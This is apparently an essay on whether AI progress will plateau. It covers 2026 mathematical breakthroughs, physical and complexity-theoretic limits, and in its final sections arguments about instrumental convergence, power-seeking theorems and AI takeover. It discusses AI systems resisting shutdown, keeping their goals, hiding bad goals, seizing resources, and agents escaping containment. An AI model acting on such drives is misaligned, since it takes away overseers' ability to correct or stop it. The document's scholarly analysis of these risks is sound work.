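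### The record of predicted plateaus

The most damaging part of Alexander's letter is its review of Pinker's past predictions. By Alexander's account, Pinker has doubted since GPT-2 in 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a 2022 exchange in which Pinker and Marcus were more struck by GPT-3's blunders, while Alexander and Aaronson were more struck by its abilities.

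In one of those blunders, the models of the time gave the wrong number of trophies on a table after somebody added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would fix such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the question correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. It has improved exponentially, at least on METR's time horizons.

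LeCun made a similar mistake. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within a couple of years.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have expected clear warnings before an AI takeover, and would have said to panic only once those warnings came. Examples were AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Both things happened in 2026, and he complains that people now say they will worry only at some later milestone.

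The optimists' record isn't good either. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The failed predictions of a plateau still discredit the argument that later models will get something wrong because the current one does. They don't prove that there is no plateau, since the forecasters may have put it too low.

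### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest evidence against an early plateau comes from mathematics. In mid-2025, AI matched the best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October, published full or partial solutions to 372 of them. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems posed. The average result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000.

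Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

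Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November using the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Alpöge published it as millions of lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

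djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. AI also isn't just good at searching for counterexamples, which made up about a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

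Marcus's warning about benchmarks has little force here. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and a developer can't game a 150-year-old conjecture. He may still be right that the machine's process differs from human thought, but that no longer gives much reason to expect weak results in mathematics.

The evidence on the abstraction barrier is less clear. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer comments on two problems that OpenAI's model solved using a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field. He says the problems "could not be farther apart", calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he is stunned.

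A defender of the barrier could reply that the model only found new places to use Sauer's trick. But Sauer begins with the common saying that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. A barrier that allows work like this would also allow most of what mathematicians do. Mathematics can't test the other half of Lerchner's claim, which is about drawing new concepts from raw observation.

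### Where answers can't be checked

Some mathematicians deny that solved problems are the right measure of progress. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call OpenAI's October release industrial pollution. They argue that mathematicians have limited attention and that a result becomes knowledge only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines a future in which AI is robustly superhuman at mathematics but progress in the field still stalls, though he says this isn't a prediction.

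These worries about the future of mathematics are serious, but they are poor evidence of a limit on AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could do many new things. He adds that people who don't mind doing so could leave the understanding to AI too.

Even in mathematics, a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement correctly translates the original question. Lean, one such checker, defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a statement that fails to exclude zero as a divisor can have a trivial answer. The public website Left to Solve invites people to point their AI agents at 45,232 open problems, and by 1 December news reports credited it with 2,616 solutions. Many of the accepted proofs address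 the wrong question, according to *SP-03* (2026), on the blog Number 10.

Outside mathematics and programming, feedback is usually slower and less reliable. A political forecast takes months to check, and a drug trial takes years. It may never be clear whether advice about how to run a country was good, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. AI's progress in proving theorems therefore shows much less about what present methods can do in these fields than about what they can do with fast, nearly perfect feedback.

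Skills carry over to other tasks to some extent, as Alexander's examples of sonnets and forecasting suggest. But models have failed to design useful evaluations for METR, which may already show the limit that critics expect. AI's past successes are a reason not to call this a plateau, though nobody has an automatic score for designing evaluations that could be used to train the weakness away.

AI could make large improvements to itself through AI research with checkable results, such as making programs faster. It is much harder to check whether a new model will pursue its developers' goals once it is more capable than they are. If present methods stall on tasks like that, AI could become superhuman at building more powerful systems while remaining mediocre at making them safe.

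## What physics, logic and unpredictability forbid

Some limits will apply to every machine AI companies build, even if they replace today's methods with much better ones. No signal can travel faster than light, and no program can answer every well-posed question. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. How much these limits matter depends on how high they are. A limit just above the human level would rule out superintelligence, but one a million times higher would leave plenty of room for it.

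### Energy, speed and distance

Erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this bound in 1961. At room temperature it is about 2.9×10^−21 joules.

Nvidia's H100 chip draws about 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. To compare both with the bound, suppose the brain also performs 10^15 operations a second, though estimates differ by several factors of ten. Suppose also that each operation erases 1,000 bits, since adding or multiplying two numbers uses many logic gates.

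| | Joules per operation | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 7×10^−13 | 240,000 |
| Human brain | 2×10^−14 | 7,000 |
| Landauer's minimum for 1,000 bits | 2.9×10^−18 | 1 |

On these assumptions the brain is 35 times as efficient as the chip, but still far from the minimum. If it performs 10^17 operations a second, it comes within a factor of 70 of that minimum. But a machine isn't limited to the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. Computers that never erase information could in principle use less energy than Landauer's bound, though nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

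Bremermann's limit caps how fast matter can process information. It equals the speed of light squared divided by Planck's constant, or about 1.4×10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. If each H100 operation counts as 1,000 bits, the chip processes 10^18 bits a second, and a kilogram of matter at the limit would process about 10^32 times as many. Other obstacles will limit engineers long before this one does, because reaching it would mean using the computer's entire mass as energy.

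Light travels only ten centimetres in one tick of a three-gigahertz clock, so the speed of light already prevents the distant parts of a large computer from working in lockstep. But even fast nerve signals travel at only around 100 metres a second, and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. In that time a signal in an optical fibre covers 300 kilometres, so a computer as wide as Belgium could send a signal from one end to the other about as quickly as a brain can.

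None of these limits is close enough to the human level to stop AI there. They also leave it largely unclear what a superintelligence could achieve. Genewein and colleagues point out that you can't easily work out from these limits whether it could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### Questions that no program can answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of H's answer, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". H would be wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

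Kurt Gödel had proved a related result five years earlier. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that covers basic arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers don't follow from the axioms. Adding a missing statement as a new axiom produces a larger set that still leaves out other true statements.

More intelligence can't overcome either theorem. But people have no general method for these questions either, so the theorems don't limit machines to less than humans can do. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees. He thinks human understanding may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce, partly because mathematicians can recognise that a statement is true even when Gödel's theorem shows that a given set of axioms can't prove it. However, they must know that the axioms are consistent, and a computer given that fact could reach the same conclusion.

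Turing's theorem implies that nobody can write a test that correctly determines, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular harmful thing. Developers can still prove that a particular program is safe if they design it to make a proof feasible, but today's neural networks aren't designed that way.

### A perfect agent that nobody can run

The same kind of impossibility affects the best-known theory of maximum intelligence. Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, devised an ideal agent called AIXI. It starts by treating every world that a computer could simulate as possibly its own, giving simpler worlds more weight. It rules out worlds that don't fit its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across those that remain.

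The Legg-Hutter score, Genewein and colleagues' model of general intelligence, uses the same weights:

score of agent π = sum over all computable worlds μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in world μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that world. Each extra bit halves the world's weight in the score. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, although a specialised agent can beat it in a particular world.

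Nobody can run AIXI, because nobody can calculate K in general. To show that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those run for a very long time with no sign of whether they will stop. Computable approximations of AIXI improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need enormous increases for modest gains.

AIXI also shows how little data an ideal learner would need. Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces a world that is a fixed sequence of bits. The learner predicts each bit by a weighted vote of all the programs that have been right so far. Each wrong prediction removes at least half the remaining weight, because the programs that voted for it drop out. The right program starts with a weight of 2^−1000 and never drops out, so the learner can make at most about 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. The shortest description of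 the real world could be vastly longer than 1,000 bits, but today's language models, which train on trillions of words, are probably far from this ideal.

AIXI considers only computable worlds but isn't computable itself, so it can't represent a world that contains itself or another agent like it. This gap matters for real machines, and Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension deals with it. They also think the theory gives some support to current methods, because a network trained to predict enormous amounts of text roughly approximates AIXI's predictor, though they call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. As an upper bound, AIXI shows that the scale of intelligence doesn't end at the human level, but it leaves out how much computing is needed, so it can't show where a real machine's limit would be.

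### Why hard problems can have good answers

Complexity theory deals with problems that a computer could solve eventually but perhaps not in any reasonable time. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe some NP problems aren't in P, but nobody has proved it.

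A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition, called a clause, has three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one must hold. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but trying every answer takes up to 2^n attempts, which for 300 variables exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

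If P and NP differ, even a superintelligence has no fast method that solves every case of 3-SAT. But a program can still be fast on the cases people care about and slow only on contrived ones. Engineers routinely solve 3-SAT problems with millions of variables when they check chip designs.

An approximate answer may also be good enough. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight ways to set them, so choosing every value by a coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Guaranteeing noticeably more than seven-eighths whenever all the clauses can be satisfied is as hard as solving 3-SAT exactly, but that guarantee, too, is about the worst case.

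In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses chess to show how quickly possibilities multiply. With about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, a player would have to examine roughly 4×10^88 sequences to be sure of the best one. He concludes that no physical computer can plan by examining every possibility, and that any real intelligence needs a sense of what is relevant. This is right, and perfect play may be out of reach for everyone. But humans are far from perfect play, and chess programs have beaten every human for decades while examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences.

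### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P versus NP concerns whether a fast method exists. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi made a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) time in the worst case, for some fixed ε above zero. If this is true, a better algorithm might lower ε from 0.4 to 0.3, but none could lower it to zero. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems have relied on the hypothesis.

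On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with another refutation, which an internal Claude model had discovered and which Anthropic had put into Lean. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n)))

The O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n/√(log n) takes the place of ε and shrinks towards zero very slowly as n grows. With base-2 logarithms and the constant left out, it is 0.75 when n is 2^64 and still 0.31 when n is 2^1024.

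The square root comes from a step that the Anthropic algorithm repeats. As Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, the algorithm first turns the formula into a network of K tables, each sharing some bits with every other, and the task becomes a sum over all values of those bits. It rewrites this sum as a combination of sums that are easier to calculate, merges the tables into groups, and does the same again with the groups. Each extra level squares the number of tables the method handles and divides the exponent of its running time by about √2. Starting from two tables, j levels handle K = 2^(2^j) tables, so log K is 2^j. The exponent shrinks by a factor of (√2)^j, which is √(log K).

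Neither algorithm is usable in practice. Majdoddin calculates that, even after his improvements, Anthropic's would overtake the best older methods only at a size of at least 2^420 clauses, for a counting version of the problem with as many clauses as variables. That is about 10^126, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates that it would overtake them at 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also proves that no algorithm in a broad class with the same design could help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Szeider shows in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

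Human researchers soon found a shorter proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) but allows the new one. They prove that it preserves most of the earlier lower bounds with slightly smaller exponents. For example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out any method much faster than 2^(n^0.5) for finding a route that visits every point of a flat network exactly once and returns to the start. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49). The new running time is also consistent with the belief that P and NP differ.

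The gains don't extend to every similar problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists some that benefit, such as choosing the fewest points that touch every link in a network. But if the chosen points must also form a connected group, the natural translation into 3-SAT needs about n·log n variables, according to the paper. The extra factor of log n outweighs the saving of √(log n)/log log n.

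Another assumed limit proved false the same month. Computer scientists had conjectured that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps, but Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did it in about n^1.9992, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). For a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The paper argues that such refutations make it more important to prove lower bounds that don't depend on any conjecture.

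The distinction between theorems and conjectures also matters for superintelligence. The halting problem has been proven undecidable, so no machine will ever solve it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was an informed guess about what algorithms couldn't do, and AI overturned it. P ≠ NP has much stronger support, but it is still a conjecture.

### Is human-like thought too hard to learn?

Some researchers have used complexity theory to argue against the feasibility of human-level AI itself. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and co-authors imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and as much error-free data on human behaviour as she likes. She has to find a program of limited size that responds to situations as a person might. The program only has to do this somewhat better than chance.

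Van Rooij and her co-authors prove that, under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP, no practical method can always find a small program that reproduces a set of behaviour well, even when one exists. Some sets of behaviour follow a rule that a small program could reproduce perfectly, while for others no small program can do better than chance. A method that always found a good program when one existed could tell these two cases apart, which is known to be as hard as the hardest problems in NP. They conclude that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, and that current systems are at best decoys.

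In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers even behaviour constructed to be as hard to learn as possible, but human behaviour has a great deal of structure. To repair the proof, its defenders would have to define "human-like" precisely. They would also have to show that the particular learning method is badly suited to human behaviour, since every method finds some patterns more easily than others.

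Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. Nothing in the proof is specific to people, so the same reasoning would make it intractable to learn to play chess or translate French, which machines have learned to do. The proof also concerns how the difficulty grows as situations get larger without limit. Such a result may have no bearing on problems of realistic size, and the new 3-SAT algorithms show that the same is true of results that make a problem easier.

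*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It claims that human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment, and that mathematics can describe such a system only partially. Such systems keep changing, so statistics from their past may not hold in future. The paper infers that no computer program can reproduce the behaviour they generate, including dialogue.

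The premise about complex systems is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A program can be good at what people do without being an accurate model of a person, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. Dialogue is a poor example for the argument because it is one of the things language models do best. The point about changing statistics is stronger, and it applies to human forecasters as well as machines.

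### The limits of prediction

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's measurements are off by δ. After a time t the error is about δ·e^(λt), where λ measures how fast errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some size Δ. Setting δ·e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every 1.5 days, λ is ln 2/1.5, or about 0.46 a day. Better measurements then extend the forecast as follows.

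| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 |
| 1,000 times | 15 |
| 1,000,000 times | 30 |
| 1,000,000,000 times | 45 |

The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones. A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model or get more out of the same measurements, but it couldn't recover information that nobody had collected. The best possible forecasts of this kind may be quite close to what people can already produce with their instruments and computers.

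Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a broader, non-mathematical argument. He accepts that computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems. But he argues that most important decisions concern complex systems such as societies, markets and ecosystems, whose future depends on chance and on countless unrecorded facts, so extra reasoning brings diminishing returns. Crime statistics, for instance, may show where burglaries are likely, but no system could predict from them who will commit which crime and when. He applies the same point to self-improvement, since an AI that rewrites its own code learns nothing new about the outside world.

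He supports this with a finding that AI agents still do much worse than people on open-ended research, even with plenty of computing power. That finding fits his argument poorly, because if people do better at the same tasks, the agents haven't reached a limit set by the world's unpredictability and have room to improve.

Strict limits on prediction also leave other ways to do better. A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it reliably makes money. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 even bets has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. In markets and other areas with many similar decisions, slightly better judgement can be worth a lot.

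An agent can also act instead of only predicting. Nobody can forecast which way a broom balanced on a palm will have tipped a minute from now, but a person can keep it upright by moving the hand several times a second. If errors double every 1.5 days, an agent that corrects its course once a day lets each error grow by 59% before it responds, while one that responds every hour lets it grow by only 2%. Genewein and colleagues list faster thinking and faster input and output among the advantages of AI that increase with computing power, and chaos does little to prevent this kind of superiority, provided the agent has the means to intervene.

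Experiments supply information that reasoning can't. Heylighen agrees that knowledge has to come from contact with the world, but he thinks people will remain essential to getting it, with support from AI, robots and instruments. His view describes today's research better than it shows a permanent limit on machines, since an AI can already design an experiment and have a laboratory carry it out.

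The more experiments intelligence makes unnecessary, the more it would speed up this work. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation in which intelligence only reduces the number of wasted tests. If one test in five is productive, for example, even an agent that wastes none can finish at most five times as fast. The paper acknowledges that real intelligence does more. A researcher may learn from one test what another would have shown, or find a general rule that makes a series of tests unnecessary.

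The remaining experiments would take as long as ever, but copies of an AI could run many of them at once.

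## Why a superintelligent system might work against human control

The limits of physics and mathematics allow machines far more capable than people, but don't determine what those machines would do. The argument that they might work against human control starts from the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Training shapes a system's behaviour rather than setting its goals directly, so it may acquire goals its developers didn't intend. Most goals would give it reasons to keep running and gain resources. If people then tried to stop it, it could be capable enough to prevent them.

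Here, a system has a goal if it chooses actions by how well they bring about some outcome, whether or not it feels anything. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks why an intelligent system would need goals at all, since most technology does its job without any. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) expects companies to build systems that plan towards goals anyway, because many valuable tasks require planning.

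### Intelligence and goals

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the idea to David Hume, who argued that reason serves the passions and can't produce them. On this view, a machine built to calculate the digits of π wouldn't conclude that human happiness was a worthier goal just because it became more intelligent.

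Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, but doesn't lead it to conclude that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty, even if it learns what people mean by "good".

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Carlsmith points out that intelligence and certain goals could still go together in practice, and today's systems learn from human writing and from tasks that people chose. The thesis means we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will automatically be good, but it doesn't show that the machine's goals will be bad.

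### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers reward behaviour they can measure, which may not be quite what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone on Earth tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

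Even a well-chosen reward can produce the wrong goal if another goal would have earned the same reward in training. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had always helped it earn rewards, so nothing in training had taught it to treat keys only as a way to open chests.

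Thorstad accepts that errors like these will happen and that some will go unnoticed. But a system that slightly overvalued green tea would also count as misaligned, and nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires a system so badly misaligned that it would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment in pursuit of its goal. He says no known example of a system learning the wrong goal is nearly that severe, and many of the examples come from very simple systems.

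That criticism of the examples is fair. They show how goals can go wrong, but not how far wrong they will go in a more capable system. Developers may not be able to tell either, because they still can't read a neural network's goals from its billions of numbers, and a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that any system pursuing a goal efficiently would develop certain drives, whatever the goal was and without anyone programming them in. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that he based this conclusion on microeconomics rather than on speculation about machine psychology. Avoiding destruction, for example, is useful for almost any goal, because a system that has been destroyed can usually make no further progress towards it.

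*Institutional AI* (2026) lists the other tendencies as self-improvement, gaining resources, keeping present goals and behaving like a rational economic agent. Omohundro thought these tendencies would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom called the general claim instrumental convergence. In his example, even a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π would have reasons to acquire unlimited hardware and to eliminate anyone who might switch it off.

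Keeping one's goals is the most disputed item on the list. A machine that wants paperclips should expect fewer of them if someone changes it to want something else, so it seems to have a reason to resist the change. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't irrational for failing to pursue it. This argument works best for an agent that changes its own goals, and is less reassuring about one that still has a goal and expects its developers to remove it.

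The last step of the argument is that a far more capable system could succeed. Carlsmith contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A system seeking power would work against the people trying to contain it. Some writers also draw an analogy with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will choose much of how AI develops.

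He also points out that being better than humans doesn't make a system all-powerful. An attempt's success also depends on the opposition, and a world with such systems would probably have much better tools for detecting and resisting them.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

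Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on. If it stays on, it can then choose one of three final states, A, B or C, and remain there. A reward function gives shutdown and each of these three states a number, and the agent acts to get the highest number in the long run. It therefore shuts down only if shutdown has the highest number.

Four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. So three-quarters of these reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, whichever four numbers are used. If staying on led to 999 outcomes instead of three, the share would be 99.9%.

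Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with a finite number of states. It applies if one choice offers the same options as another, apart from the names of the states, plus some extra ones. For any reward function, there are then at least as many ways to rearrange the rewards among the states that favour the choice with more options as there are that favour the other. For example, being caught by a ghost in the video game Pac-Man leaves the player in a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's real score.

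They define an agent's power in a state as the average reward it could get from there, across many possible reward functions, if it always chose the best action. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5. Being able to choose among A, B and C has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such rewards. Staying on therefore counts as seeking power, even if the agent takes nothing from anyone.

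The result also requires that the agent value later rewards. If it valued only the reward from its next step, the options further ahead would make no difference, and reward functions would split evenly between the two choices.

The theorem covers only agents that behave optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to a much wider range of decision-makers, but its prediction for a trained system still depends on how far that system optimises the reward it was trained on. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

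### Trained systems are not random draws

The three-quarters figure is a share of all possible reward functions. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, so it isn't the probability that a real system will resist shutdown.

Thorstad illustrates the difference with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her. He values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Only six of the 24 ways to assign those numbers put helping her first, just as only six favoured shutdown. But that doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of growing up to prefer a crime, because his upbringing made some values far more likely than others. Training might do the same for an AI.

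He also shows that the count depends on how you describe the options. One example replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a group of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and staying out of it leads to three outcomes, ten-thirteenths of random reward functions, or 77%, favour entering it. By the same reasoning, developers could make AI safe by adding enough harmless states to Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see the ten states as essentially the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too.

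This objection is a good reason not to use the theorem to predict what real systems will do. The theorem is still correct, though, and training could make a system either more or less inclined to avoid shutdown than a random draw would. Companies reward systems for finishing tasks, and a system that has been shut down can't finish any. Unless developers also reward systems for accepting shutdown, training may favour staying on more strongly than chance would.

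### Gallow's critique and the replies

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. He argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and they might fail. Similarly, an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational if it stopped to gather resources first.

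He proves that in any single decision between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This is consistent with the three-quarters result, where the extra quarter comes entirely from the agent being able to choose A, B or C later. If one of the three were instead picked at random after the agent decided to stay on, rewards equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 would favour staying on only half the time.

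Gallow agrees that an agent with random desires would tend to favour acts that leave it more choices later. He finds that it would also tend to keep its present desires and to favour acts that leave less to chance. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. For example, a novel and disruptive machine might leave more to chance by surviving than by being destroyed. He concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

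Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and more. If the position widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or compute might, the agent would favour it under almost any goal. Survival often fits this description, because an agent that stays on can still do nothing, which has much the same effect as being off.

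But real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose four outcomes are possible. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. The table shows the agent's best possible chance of a good outcome with each power.

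| Power | Three outcomes are good, one is bad | One outcome is good, three are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 100% | 33% |
| Raise one outcome to a half | 83% | 50% |

An agent should want the first power if it is easy to please and the second if it is hard to please, so nobody can predict its choice without knowing which it is.

The problem mostly disappears for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more predictive for an AI with a good chance of dominating the world than for one surrounded by strong rivals. The argument then depends on how far ahead a single system could get. He adds that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. For example, if everyone ordering a pizza together will gladly accept anyone's suggestion, each person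 has complete power over the toppings.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow without assuming random goals. It treats people's ability to override a system as a disadvantage to that system, whatever its goal. But it concedes that predicting behaviour requires knowing the strength of an incentive as well as its direction.

The strength of the incentive matters because agents usually have more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. Heylighen objects that stories of AI takeover assume a single overriding goal, which evolved minds don't have. Thorstad, for instance, would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

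The critics are right that instrumental convergence can't show that catastrophe is the default outcome, but it does identify a persistent pressure that developers would have to outweigh with other goals or rules. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests for signs of instrumental reasoning in versions of a model saved during training. It says the concern remains, but that the critiques "change the empirical burden".

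### The claim that there is only one chance

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training would leave a superintelligence with goals nobody chose. They expect that those goals would almost certainly conflict with human survival and that the system would be capable enough to win.

Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which sets out the same case online in *The Problem* (2024). The institute argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that these goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building it would then be lethal. It expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", but thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this.

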